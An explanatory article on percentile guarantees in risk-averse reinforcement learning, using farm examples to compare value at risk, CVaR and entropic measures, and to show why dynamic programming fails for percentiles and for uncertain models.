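# Computing safe policies in reinforcement learning when standard dynamic programming does not apply

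## What does a percentile guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action changes the situation for the next. Its algorithms usually look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average reward. In medicine, farming or finance, the average can be a poor guide because one disastrous outcome may outweigh many good ones. Work on safe reinforcement learning therefore often replaces the average with a guarantee such as "at least this much reward, with 95% confidence". The guaranteed amount is a percentile of the reward, and searching for the policy with the best guarantee is called the percentile criterion.

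Percentile guarantees are hard to compute because most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem backwards, one step at a time. In its standard form, this method works for averages but not for percentiles. The phrase "95% confidence" is also ambiguous. It can refer to luck, to ignorance of how the world works, or to the reliability of a statistical procedure, and these readings lead to different numbers and algorithms.

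### The decision problem

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and rewards. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a set of lecture slides, uses pest control on a farm as its running example. The state records the size of the pest population and the weather. An action is a choice of pesticide and dose, the transition probabilities describe how the population develops afterwards, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. One episode lasts a year, so trial and error is slow. There is also no reliable simulator, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

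A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state; a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier in the season. Either kind may randomise. The return of a policy π is the total reward of one run, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step:

G(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is random because the same policy may be used in a wet spring one year and a drought the next. Its mean, the expected return ρ(π, P), depends on the policy π and the transition probabilities P. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the policy with the largest ρ. Petrik plots the seasonal profits of three policies that all have an expected profit of $1,000. One policy's profits cluster near that figure, while those of the other two spread far more widely, into heavy losses as well as large gains. A method that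 maximises expected return ranks all three equally.

### Luck and ignorance

The farmer cannot predict next year's profit for two reasons. The weather would vary even if the farmer had a perfect model of it. This is aleatory uncertainty. The strength of the pest's response to a given pesticide is fixed, but the farmer has little data on it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more field trials would reduce. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the words "internal" and "parametric" for roughly the same distinction.

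The percentile criterion has a version for each. Let α be the tolerated probability of falling short, so that α = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. In the aleatory form the transition probabilities are known, and the problem is to choose a policy π and a number y so as to

maximise y, subject to Pr( G(π) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability here runs over the seasons that could unfold. In the epistemic form the farmer has a probability distribution f over possible models P. The problem, as Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state it, is to

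maximise y, subject to Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α, with P drawn from f.

The probability is now only over models, because ρ already averages over the luck of individual seasons. Setting α to 0 gives the worst model that f allows, and α = 0.5 gives the median one. Small positive values such as 0.05 are the usual compromise.

The two guarantees fail in different ways. Suppose the farmer has an aleatory guarantee at α = 0.05 and the model behind it is right. The profit in any one season then falls below y with probability at most 5%, but if seasons are independent, the chance of at least one such season in ten years can be as high as 40%. This matters to a farm that cannot survive a single bad year. With an epistemic guarantee at the same level, there is at most a 5% chance that the policy's average return is below y. If it is below y, it stays there, because the true model does not change from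 year to year. A mistaken estimate of the pesticide's strength also hurts every farm that relies on it at the same time. More data helps prevent this second kind of failure but not the first.

The aleatory form is the older one. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, asked whether some policy reaches a given target with a given probability. They trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Filar, and published the journal version of their own paper in 1995. Their reward was the long-run average, in which much of the randomness cancels out. They showed that in an MDP where every state is reachable from every other, the best achievable probability for any target is either 0 or 1. Percentiles become interesting there only when the process can get stuck in separate groups of states with different averages. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov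 Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, call this a rather restricted setting and report that Filar and his co-authors left the discounted return as an open problem.

Delage and Mannor introduced the epistemic form in a 2007 conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, which proposed a percentile criterion for uncertain models. They developed the criterion in Delage and Mannor (2010), the article that later work usually cites. They were motivated by a practical problem. People estimate the parameters of an MDP from data, and the resulting strategy often performs quite differently from what its designer expected.

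### Value at risk and the measures below it

Both forms maximise the same function of a random quantity. That function is the value at risk (VaR), a term from finance. In the aleatory form the random quantity X is the return, and in the epistemic form it is the expected return across models. For a reward-like X, where more is better,

VaR_α(X) = sup{ z : Pr(X < z) ≤ α },

where "sup" (supremum) means, for practical purposes, the largest such z.

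The rest of this section uses an example in which a farm's season ends in one of three states, worth 10, 5 and −1 thousand dollars, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 3 + 2.5 − 0.2 = 5.3. At α = 0.2 the VaR is 5, because the outcome falls below 5 exactly 20% of the time. At α = 0.05 the VaR drops to −1.

Papers define VaR differently, and the choice can change the result. The formula above is the one in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). Xia and Pan define VaR as the smallest λ with Pr(X ≤ λ) ≥ α, which gives −1 instead of 5 at α = 0.2. The two definitions normally agree for continuous quantities, but with discrete outcomes they can differ when α exactly equals a cumulative probability, as it does here. Some authors also write the level as 0.8 or 0.95 where others write 0.2 or 0.05.

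VaR depends on how often the outcome falls short, not on how far. If the −1 in the example were −1,000, the VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 5, although one season in five would now bankrupt the farm. So a policy that maximises VaR may concentrate all its risk in the worst α share of cases, where the size of a loss does not affect VaR. Whether this is a defect depends on the application. If any loss beyond some threshold bankrupts the farm, how far the loss exceeds that threshold may hardly matter to the farmer, though it will matter to the bank.

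The usual repair is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst α share of outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = sup over z of { z − (1/α) · E( max(z − X, 0) ) }.

At α = 0.4, the worst 40% of seasons in the example consist of the 20% that yield −1 and another 20% taken from those that yield 5. Their average, the CVaR, is 2, while the VaR is 5. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead, the VaR stays the same and the CVaR falls to −497.5. Petrik warns that the common shortcut of defining CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the VaR is wrong for discrete quantities. Here it would give (0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.7, or about 3.3, because it includes the full 50% of seasons that yield 5 instead of only 20%.

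The entropic risk measure (ERM) handles bad outcomes differently, by weighting them exponentially:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) · log E( exp(−βX) ), with β > 0.

As β approaches 0, the ERM approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst outcome. The ERM is hard to interpret as a guarantee because it contains no α. It also depends on the unit in which rewards are measured. A β that produces mild caution when rewards are in thousands of dollars produces extreme caution when the same rewards are in dollars.

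Entropic value at risk (EVaR) brings the tolerated probability back in:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(X) + (log α)/β }.

The EVaR formula comes from the Chernoff bound: for any β > 0, the probability that X is at most t is no more than exp(βt) · E(exp(−βX)). Setting this limit equal to α and solving for t gives t = ERM_β(X) + (log α)/β, so X falls below that number with probability at most α. Every β therefore gives a lower bound on the VaR, and EVaR is the largest of these bounds. In the example at α = 0.4, the best β is about 0.41, where the ERM is 2.42 and the correction term (log α)/β is −2.23, so the EVaR is about 0.19.

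The order of the three numbers, 5, 2 and 0.19, is no accident of the example. For every X and every α between 0 and 1,

VaR_α(X) ≥ CVaR_α(X) ≥ EVaR_α(X).

The first inequality holds because CVaR averages outcomes that are no better than the VaR. The second follows from writing CVaR and EVaR as worst-case averages under reweighted probabilities, as Hau and colleagues do for finitely many outcomes. CVaR is the lowest mean achievable by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. EVaR is the lowest mean under any reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities is at most log(1/α). This divergence is the average logarithm of the multipliers, so it cannot exceed log(1/α) if no multiplier exceeds 1/α. Every reweighting allowed for CVaR is therefore allowed for EVaR, which sometimes allows others too, so EVaR is at most CVaR.

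It follows that a policy with a CVaR or EVaR of y also has a percentile guarantee of at least y. The guarantee may be very loose, as when it is 0.19 and the VaR is 5, and a policy that is best for one measure need not be best for another. One reason to accept the substitute anyway is that VaR ignores the tail. Another is that VaR is hard to optimise. Petrik gives a portfolio of two stocks in three equally likely cases: the first stock returns 1, 1 and 0, and the second returns 0, −2 and 2. With α = 0.4, the VaR is 0 when all the money is in the second stock. As money moves into the first, the VaR rises to 0.67 at two thirds, falls to 0.4 at four fifths, then climbs to its best value, 1, when all the money is in the first stock. A search that accepts only improvements would stop at 0.67. CVaR, EVaR and ERM are all concave functions of the portfolio, so any local maximum is also the global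 maximum.

### When the probabilities come from data

Suppose now that the farmer does not know the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 used so far, but has records of eleven seasons, of which four ended in the state worth 10, six in the state worth 5 and one in the state worth −1. These data come from an example in Russel and Petrik's conference poster *Beyond Confidence Regions*. The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and gives (4 × 10 + 6 × 5 − 1) / 11 = 6.27. The true value is 5.3, so the estimate is almost one unit too high, because the bad state came up less often than its probability warrants. Over many sets of eleven seasons, the plug-in estimate would be above the true value about half the time, so it offers roughly a 50% guarantee.

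A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters behave like counts. Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) treats all triples of probabilities as equally likely, and adding the counts from the eleven observations gives the posterior, Dirichlet(5, 7, 2). Under this posterior, the expected value of a season has a mean of (50 + 35 − 2) / 14 = 5.93 and a standard deviation of 0.94. A normal approximation puts its 20th percentile at 5.93 − 0.84 × 0.94, or about 5.1. This is the epistemic VaR at α = 0.2, so given these records and this prior, the expected value is at least 5.1 with a probability of about 80%. The true expected value, 5.3, satisfies this bound.

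At α = 0.05, the same approximation gives about 4.4, while the aleatory VaR computed from the true probabilities was −1. Both are "95% guarantees" for the same farm, but the first concerns the average over many seasons and the second concerns a single season. A farmer who confuses them will be badly surprised in about one year out of five. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would shrink the posterior standard deviation from 0.94 to 0.31 but would not change the probability of the bad season.

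The Bayesian statement is only as reliable as its prior. If the farmer starts with Dirichlet(1, 1, 3), which is like adding two extra imaginary seasons in the worst state, the 20th percentile drops from about 5.1 to about 4.2. The prior matters this much because there are only eleven observations.

A frequentist guarantee does without a prior. As Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, put the difference, the Bayesian treats the true model as random and holds the dataset fixed, and the frequentist does the reverse. The frequentist promise therefore attaches to a procedure. Behzadian and colleagues write it in terms of two functions of the dataset D: F(D) is the policy that the procedure recommends, and G(D) is here the return that it claims for that policy. The requirement is

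Pr( ρ(F(D), P) ≥ G(D) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where P is the true model, whatever it may be, and the probability runs over the datasets that P could have produced.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for the example. It applies to the average of n independent draws from any distribution on a range of width w, and the guaranteed value is the sample average minus w · √( log(1/α) / (2n) ). With w = 11, n = 11 and α = 0.2, the deduction is just under 3 and the guaranteed value is 3.3. This is lower than the Bayesian figure of 5.1, partly because the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of true probabilities and partly because the inequality is crude, using only the range of the outcomes. More generally, Behzadian and colleagues say that frequentist guarantees need no prior but, without a good one, may need an excessive amount of data to be useful.

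Under the frequentist guarantee, a farmer has no way to tell whether their dataset is one of the unlucky ones that give too high a bound. If all eleven seasons had ended in the best state, Hoeffding's bound would have been 7.0, well above the true 5.3. The guarantee still holds as long as the total probability of such datasets is small enough.

The calculation above also assumed a single policy, chosen before looking at the records. If the farmer uses the same records to compare a hundred policies and keeps the one with the highest bound, that policy quite likely looks better in the records than it is, and its bound no longer holds with 80% confidence. A frequentist has to correct for this, either with bounds that hold for all the candidate policies at once or with fresh data. The Bayesian guarantee still holds after the selection, if one accepts the prior, because it is already conditional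 on the data used to choose the policy.

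## Why does dynamic programming work for averages and fail for percentiles?

Suppose the farmer knows the transition probabilities exactly, so that luck is the only uncertainty left. Finding the policy with the highest average return is then routine, even with thousands of states. Finding the one with the highest VaR is much harder because percentiles do not combine the way averages do. If you average the returns within each group and then average the results, weighted by group size, you get the overall average. Dynamic programming relies on combining results this way at every step.

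### The Bellman equation, line by line

Take a season with three decisions and a fixed policy that looks only at the current state. Let r(s) be the reward that the policy earns in state s, let S₁ and S₂ be the random states at the second and third decisions, and let v₀(s) be the expected return from s at the start of the season. Petrik derives the Bellman equation from the definition of v₀ in steps like these:

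v₀(s) = E[ r(s) + γ·r(S₁) + γ²·r(S₂) | S₀ = s ]

= r(s) + E[ γ·r(S₁) + γ²·r(S₂) | S₀ = s ] (translation invariance)

= r(s) + γ · E[ r(S₁) + γ·r(S₂) | S₀ = s ] (positive homogeneity)

= r(s) + γ · E[ E[ r(S₁) + γ·r(S₂) | S₁ ] | S₀ = s ] (tower property)

= r(s) + γ · E[ v₁(S₁) | S₀ = s ] (definition of v₁)

Translation invariance means that adding a constant to an outcome adds the same constant to its mean. The first reward is certain once the farmer is in s, so it can move outside the expectation. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying an outcome by a positive constant, here the discount factor γ, multiplies its mean by the same constant. The tower property, E[X] = E[ E[X | Y] ], means that averaging X within each value of Y and then averaging the results over Y gives the mean of X. The inner expectation is v₁, the expected return from S₁ onwards. It depends on S₁ alone because in an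 MDP the current state and the policy fix the probabilities of everything that follows.

To find the best policy, the farmer compares actions. With v*ₜ(s) for the highest expected return from s at step t, the equation becomes

v*ₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v*ₜ₊₁(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This version also uses monotonicity: raising the value of one next state never lowers the average. The farmer can therefore find the best continuation from each next state separately, without asking how likely that state is or what would happen in the others. The calculation starts at the last decision and fills in a table of values backwards.

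### What the equation makes possible

For a season of 50 steps with 100 states and 5 actions, the backward pass takes about 50 × 100² × 5 = 2.5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Comparing policies one at a time is infeasible, because there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, ways to assign one action to each state. In general, the backward pass takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems without a fixed end can also be solved in polynomial time, using a linear programme built from the same equation.

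The equation also limits how complicated the best policy has to be. If the problem has no fixed end and γ is below 1, the same action is best whenever the farmer returns to a state, because the equation is the same at every step. So some stationary policy is at least as good as any policy that uses the full history. This policy doesn't need to randomise either, because the average value of several actions never exceeds the value of the best one.

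Most reinforcement learning algorithms are ways of solving this equation. Value iteration starts from any guess of the values, computes the right-hand side for every state and uses the results as its next guess. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. Policy iteration first solves the equation for a fixed policy, which removes the maximum and leaves a system of linear equations. It then changes the policy in each state to the action with the largest right-hand side, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

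When the transition probabilities are unknown, experience takes the place of the sum. Temporal-difference learning observes one move from s to s′ with reward r and adjusts its estimate by a small step η:

v(s) ← v(s) + η · [ r + γ·v(s′) − v(s) ].

Over many such moves, the average of r + γ·v(s′) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the policy in use. Q-learning does the same for a number Q(s, a) attached to each state and action, but replaces v(s′) with the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over the next action a′. Actor-critic methods combine a critic, which typically estimates values by temporal differences, with an actor, which makes an action more likely when the bracket above is positive. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel observe in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that temporal-difference learning and Q-learning select actions by their average future rewards. Any limit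 on dynamic programming with a known model therefore applies to them, since learning the model from data only makes the task harder.

### A farm with two crops

A farmer grows an early crop and then a late crop in the same field, with no discounting. The early crop earns $0 or $10,000 with equal probability and leaves the field in the same state either way. For the late crop, the farmer can plant a safe variety that earns $2,000 or a risky one that earns $10,000 with probability 0.6 and loses $5,000 otherwise. The farmer wants to maximize VaR at α = 0.25, which is the level of total earnings that can be guaranteed with 75% confidence.

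Dynamic programming would begin with the late crop. The safe variety has a VaR of 2. The risky one has a 40% chance of losing 5, above the tolerated 25%, so its VaR is −5. The farmer therefore plants the safe variety. The season then returns 2 or 12 with equal probability, so the VaR of the whole season is 2.

There are only four deterministic policies, so it is easy to check this answer against the full distribution of returns.

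| Policy for the late crop | Possible returns (probability) | Mean | VaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 (0.5), 12 (0.5) | 7 | 2 |
| Always risky | −5 (0.2), 5 (0.2), 10 (0.3), 20 (0.3) | 9 | 5 |
| Risky only after an early 0 | −5 (0.2), 10 (0.3), 12 (0.5) | 8 | 10 |
| Risky only after an early 10 | 2 (0.5), 5 (0.2), 20 (0.3) | 8 | 2 |

The step-by-step answer ties for the worst guarantee. Always planting the risky variety guarantees 5, and planting it only when the early crop earns nothing guarantees 10. No policy can guarantee more than 10, because the early crop earns nothing in half of all seasons and the late crop never earns more than 10.

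Considering the late crop alone, the risky variety is ruled out because it fails 40% of the time and the farmer tolerates a loss in only 25% of seasons. But if the farmer plants it only when the early crop brings in 0, which happens in half of all seasons, it causes a loss in 20% of seasons, which is within the limit. When the early crop brings in 10, the farmer has no reason to take the risk, because the safe variety already brings the total to 12.

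VaR lacks the tower property, so calculating it in two stages can give the wrong answer. Under the always-risky policy, the VaR of the season's return is −5 given an early 0 and 5 given an early 10. The VaR of those two equally likely numbers is −5, but the VaR of the return itself is 5. For the mean, the first stage gives 4 and 14, and the second averages them to get 9, as in the table.

The two-stage number was too low here, which errs on the side of caution, but it can also be too high. Suppose that an early and a late frost each strike with probability 0.2, independently, and that either one cuts the season's return from 10 to 0. At α = 0.25, the VaR after a spring without frost is 10, because the late frost has only a 20% chance of striking. The early frost has the same chance, so the second stage of the calculation also gives 10. But 36% of seasons have at least one frost, which makes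 the true VaR 0. A guarantee computed by step-by-step VaR can therefore be false, because each stage leaves out a risk below 25% even when the risks together exceed 25%.

VaR has the other properties used in the derivation. In Petrik's comparison of the common risk measures below, only the mean and the worst case have all three properties.

| Measure | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Tower property |
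|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | no |
| ERM | yes | no | yes |

### Why a state no longer has a value

When the objective is the mean, the field has a value of 4 before the late crop, the expected profit of the risky variety, whatever the early crop earned. No single value works for VaR, because the best policy is to plant the risky variety if the early crop earned 0 and the safe one if it earned 10, although the field is in the same state in both cases. A table with one entry per state and action, as in Q-learning, gives the same ranking of the varieties in both cases, so it cannot represent this policy.

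Randomising does not make up for the missing memory. If the farmer plants the risky variety with probability q regardless of the early crop, the VaR is 5 when q is at least 5/6 and 2 otherwise. With memory, randomising is unnecessary. Xia and Pan prove that for a finite number of steps some deterministic policy achieves the highest VaR, though it may depend on the history. With ten possible outcomes per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. In the farm example, the only part of the history that matters is the reward collected so far, so adding it to the state would be enough. Computing the best VaR policy is still NP-hard in general.

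Distributional reinforcement learning stores the entire probability distribution of the future return for each state and action, instead of a single number. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) analyses an idealised version of this method, which works backwards through an ordinary MDP and picks the action with the best-scoring distribution in each state. For problems with finitely many steps and no discounting, the paper shows that the extra information does not enlarge the set of objectives that can be optimised exactly. Among objectives that change continuously with the distribution, this set contains only the mean and the exponential utilities, which are the ERM family in different notation.

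Their argument rests on two requirements. First, adding the same sure amount to two distributions must not reverse their ranking, because the choice of action cannot depend on rewards already collected. Second, mixing both distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse their ranking. They call this independence. VaR is not continuous, so their main theorem does not cover it, but they note that percentiles violate independence. In the farm example, a sure 2 on its own has a higher VaR than the risky variety. But if each is mixed equally with a sure 12, the mixture with the sure 2 has a VaR of 2 and the mixture with the risky variety has a VaR of 10. Even with a full description of the risky variety's profits, the farmer cannot tell which choice gives the higher overall VaR without considering the other half of the seasons.

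Defourny and colleagues trace the problem to the probabilities of reaching other states. A backward calculation cannot use these probabilities because they depend on earlier actions that it has not chosen yet. In the farm example, suppose the early crop earns 0 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Planting the risky variety after an early 0 would then cause a loss in 28% of seasons, which is above the limit. The best guarantee drops to 2, which the farmer gets by planting the safe variety instead. So the right choice after an early 0 depends on how likely an early 10 was, even though the farmer already knows that it did not happen.

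The same difficulty arises when the percentile is a constraint and the mean is the objective. Defourny and colleagues give a two-decision problem in which the agent must maximise the expected return while keeping the probability of a positive return at 0.5 or more. Searching over whole policies gives an expected return of 1.32 if the agent may randomise and 1.12 if not. They then impose the constraint separately in each state reachable after the first decision, so that step-by-step planning works again. This satisfies the original constraint but lowers the expected return, slightly with randomisation (to 1.29) and much more without it (to 0.92).

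### Changing plans halfway through the season

Another problem is that the farmer may not want to carry out the best policy. At the start of the season, the farmer decides to plant the risky variety if the early crop earns nothing. When that happens, the farmer recomputes the VaR of the two varieties at the same α of 0.25 and gets −5 for the risky one and 2 for the safe one. The farmer therefore plants the safe variety, even though the original plan already covered the case where the early crop earns nothing.

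Economists and decision theorists call this time inconsistency. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, call a policy time consistent if it is optimal at the outset and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a parallel definition for risk measures, stated in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, if two plans give the same reward today and one will look at least as good as the other tomorrow whatever happens, that plan must look at least as good today. VaR violates this. After the early crop, "always safe" scores better than "risky only after an early 0" if the crop earned 0, and the two score the same if it earned 10. But before the early crop, "always safe" scores 2 and the other plan scores 10.

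A farmer who recalculates this way plants the safe variety every time, so the guarantee for the season is 2 instead of 10. Defourny and colleagues point out that people often optimise such criteria in rolling-horizon systems, which solve the problem again at every step and carry out only the first action. With a VaR objective, such a system can compute the best plan at the start and then not follow it.

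Defourny and colleagues see the inconsistency as a reason to question the criterion. It seems odd that a farmer who knows the early crop has failed should care how likely it was to succeed. But a percentile guarantee is a promise about the whole season. Suppose a lender needs the farm to earn at least 10. The farm does so in 80% of seasons if the farmer sticks to the plan, and in 50% if the farmer recalculates. The lender therefore has good reason to hold the farmer to the plan, even though the farmer, who now faces a 40% chance of losing 5, has a reason to abandon it. Mathematics can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on whom the guarantee is meant to protect.

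Shapiro and Li stress that whether a plan is inconsistent also depends on the measure the farmer uses later. Suppose the farmer tolerates a shortfall probability of 0.5 after an early 0 and none after an early 10. These two levels average 0.25, and using them makes the later calculations agree with the original plan. Shapiro and Li prove a much more general result, that for almost any policy one can construct later risk measures under which it is time consistent. The policy only has to avoid choices that are certain to have a higher immediate cost than some alternative. This condition is very weak, and all four policies in the farm example meet it, including the two that guarantee only 2. The constructed measures also depend on the policy they are supposed to justify. This kind of consistency is therefore no evidence that a policy is good.

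### Why only the entropic family remains

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) gives a two-line proof that ERM has the tower property. By definition, exp(−β · ERM_β(X | Y)) equals E[ exp(−βX) | Y ]. Average both sides over Y and, by the tower property of the mean, the right side becomes E[ exp(−βX) ]. Taking logarithms and dividing by −β then shows that the ERM of the conditional ERMs is the ERM of X.

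Translation invariance keeps the early reward from affecting the later choice. At β = 0.05 the risky variety has an ERM of 2.6, above the safe variety's 2, so the farmer plants it after any early crop. At β = 0.1 its ERM falls to 1.3, so the farmer never plants it. No β makes the farmer strictly prefer the policy that guarantees 10, so in this example ERM makes dynamic programming possible by excluding the kind of policy that scores well under VaR.

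Other measures might be expected to have the same advantage and to resemble a percentile more closely. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that there are none, under the following conditions:

- The measure is defined for all bounded random amounts, assigns 0 to a sure 0, never falls when outcomes improve, and is translation invariant.
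- It is law invariant, so its value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total, and not on when the farmer learns the outcome.
- It is relevant, which means that any loss with positive probability, however small, lowers it below 0.
- It is time consistent: for every later date there is a conditional version of the measure, and applying the measure to the conditional values gives the original value.
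- Each period brings fresh, continuously distributed randomness.

Every measure that meets these conditions is an ERM for some β above −∞, with the mean and the worst case included as limits. Negative values of β represent risk-seeking preferences. The best case, β = −∞, fails the relevance condition because a loss that is less than certain leaves the best outcome unchanged. If the measure must also never penalise diversification, β cannot be negative. If it must be positively homogeneous as well, only the mean and the worst case remain.

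The proof starts with a bet that wins or loses a small amount ε on a fair coin toss. For one β, ERM assigns this bet the same value as the measure does. Law invariance and time consistency force the measure to value every later toss in the same way, so the value of one toss determines the value of any bet made up of many tosses and a rule for when to stop. Kupper and Schachermayer show that such bets can approximate any bounded distribution as ε shrinks, so the measure agrees with ERM on all bounded distributions. Their argument uses infinitely many periods. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two periods are enough.

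CVaR and EVaR meet all the conditions except time consistency, so the theorem rules out a time-consistent version of either. The theorem does not apply to VaR, which is not relevant in the theorem's sense because a loss with probability below α does not affect it. The case against VaR rests instead on counterexamples such as the farm. Kupper and Schachermayer cite earlier ones for both VaR and CVaR. Step-by-step planning with these measures may still find the best policy in a particular small MDP, but it cannot be relied on to do so in every MDP.

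Discounting complicates dynamic programming even for ERM, because ERM is not positively homogeneous. Moving the discount factor outside changes the level from β to γβ: ERM_β(γX) = γ · ERM_γβ(X). The survey *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that an entropic measure is time consistent if its risk aversion stays constant over time. With discounting, risk aversion stays constant when the farmer expresses all amounts in start-of-season money. In the money of step t, the level has to be βγᵗ, so the farmer becomes less cautious over time and the best policy may depend on the step as well as the state.

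One way to avoid the theorem's restriction is to drop translation invariance. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under slightly different technical conditions, the only measures left are then the certainty equivalents u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is any continuous, strictly increasing utility function. These have the tower property, but unless u is linear or exponential, the best action can depend on the reward already collected, so the ordinary state is again not enough to choose it.

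The other way is to give up law invariance. Beiglböck and colleagues show that a weaker condition, which lets a measure also depend on when the farmer learns the outcome, allows many more time-consistent measures. These apply a one-step measure such as CVaR at every step. However, two policies with the same distribution of returns can then receive different scores. Suppose a harvest worth 10 fails completely with probability 1/4, and we apply CVaR with α = 0.5 at each step. If a single event early in the season decides whether the harvest fails, the score is 5. If the harvest fails only when spring and summer are both dry, each with probability 1/2, the probability of failure is still 1/4, but the score is 0.

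## What changes when the model itself is uncertain?

So far the farmer has known every transition probability exactly, but a real farmer estimates them from a few seasons of records and remains unsure of them. The epistemic form of the percentile criterion accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over the luck of individual seasons and taking the percentile only over models. Standard dynamic programming fails for this form too, although it handles averages well. When the unknown model stays the same from step to step, dynamic programming fails even for the mean.

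### Fixed and redrawn models

The farmer maximises the VaR of the expected return ρ(π, P), with the model P drawn from the distribution f as before. The model is unknown, but the same P applies at every step, which Petrik lists among the differences from aleatory uncertainty. If the local pests resist a pesticide in May, they will still resist it in June. One could assume instead that a new model is drawn independently from f at every step, as if a different population of pests flew in each week. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies both cases, which it calls static and resampled. We call them fixed and redrawn here.

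Their small example, adapted to the farm, shows how much the choice matters. A fertile field earns 1 per season and stays fertile for the next season with probability X. Once it loses its fertility, it earns nothing more. The farmer has no decisions to make and considers all values of X between 0 and 1 equally likely. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

If X is fixed, the expected return is 1 + 0.9X + 0.81X² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9X). Its average over all values of X is −ln(0.1)/0.9, or 2.56. If X is redrawn every season, the field has a 1/2 chance of surviving each season, whatever happened before. The expected return v then satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, which gives 1.82.

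The probability of surviving the first season is the same in both cases, but the probabilities of surviving long runs differ. The probability of surviving ten seasons is the average of X¹⁰, which is 1/11, if X is fixed, but only 1/1,024 if X is redrawn each season. Long runs matter more when the farmer discounts less. Benyamine and colleagues use γ = 0.5, where the value is 1.39 if X is fixed and 1.33 if it is redrawn. At γ = 0.99, the values are 4.65 and 1.98.

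Dynamic programming on the average model, in which the field survives with probability 1/2, gives 1.82, but the correct answer is 2.56 if X is fixed. Even if the farmer starts value iteration from 2.56, one round changes it to 1 + 0.45 × 2.56 = 2.15, and further rounds bring it down toward 1.82.

The recursion fails here even though the mean has the tower property, because the current state no longer gives the farmer all the relevant information about the future. A field that has survived one season probably has a high X. Its chance of surviving the next season is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and its expected return from then on is 3.46. Using this number in the recursion gives the right answer, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.46 = 2.56. But the number changes again after every further season, although the field is always in the same state, "fertile".

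In this example, a recursion still gives the correct percentile. The return rises with X, so its 5th percentile is the return at X = 0.05, which is 1.05, and a recursion that uses X = 0.05 at every step also gives 1.05. With only one unknown number, the models can be ranked from worst to best in the same order at every step, which no longer works with two unknowns.

### Two pests and one pesticide

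Suppose pest A attacks in half of all seasons and pest B in the other half. The farmer believes a pesticide has a 90% chance of working against each pest, independently. The harvest is worth 10 if the pesticide works against the pest that attacks and 0 if it doesn't. The farmer wants to guarantee an average harvest at α = 0.15.

Working backwards, the farmer first considers each pest separately. A season with pest A has a 10% chance of being worth less than 10. The farmer tolerates a 15% chance, so the VaR is 10. The same is true for pest B. Both successors of the starting state are therefore worth 10, and so is their average.

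The average harvest is 10 only if the pesticide works against both pests, which has probability 0.81. With probability 0.18 it works against just one, and the average harvest is 5. With probability 0.01 it works against neither. The average harvest is therefore below 10 with probability 0.19, and the true VaR is 5. The state-by-state answer can also be too low. If the pesticide works against each pest with probability 0.8, the state-by-state answer is 0, but the true VaR is still 5.

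In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) use a recursion of this kind to compute a lower bound on the percentile criterion. In every state, the recursion computes the value one step ahead under each model and takes the percentile of those values. They prove that the recursion is a contraction, so value iteration converges to the same answer from any starting guess. But convergence does not show that the answer is a valid guarantee at the level used in each state. With α = 0.15 in every state, the recursion converges to 10 in the two-pest example.

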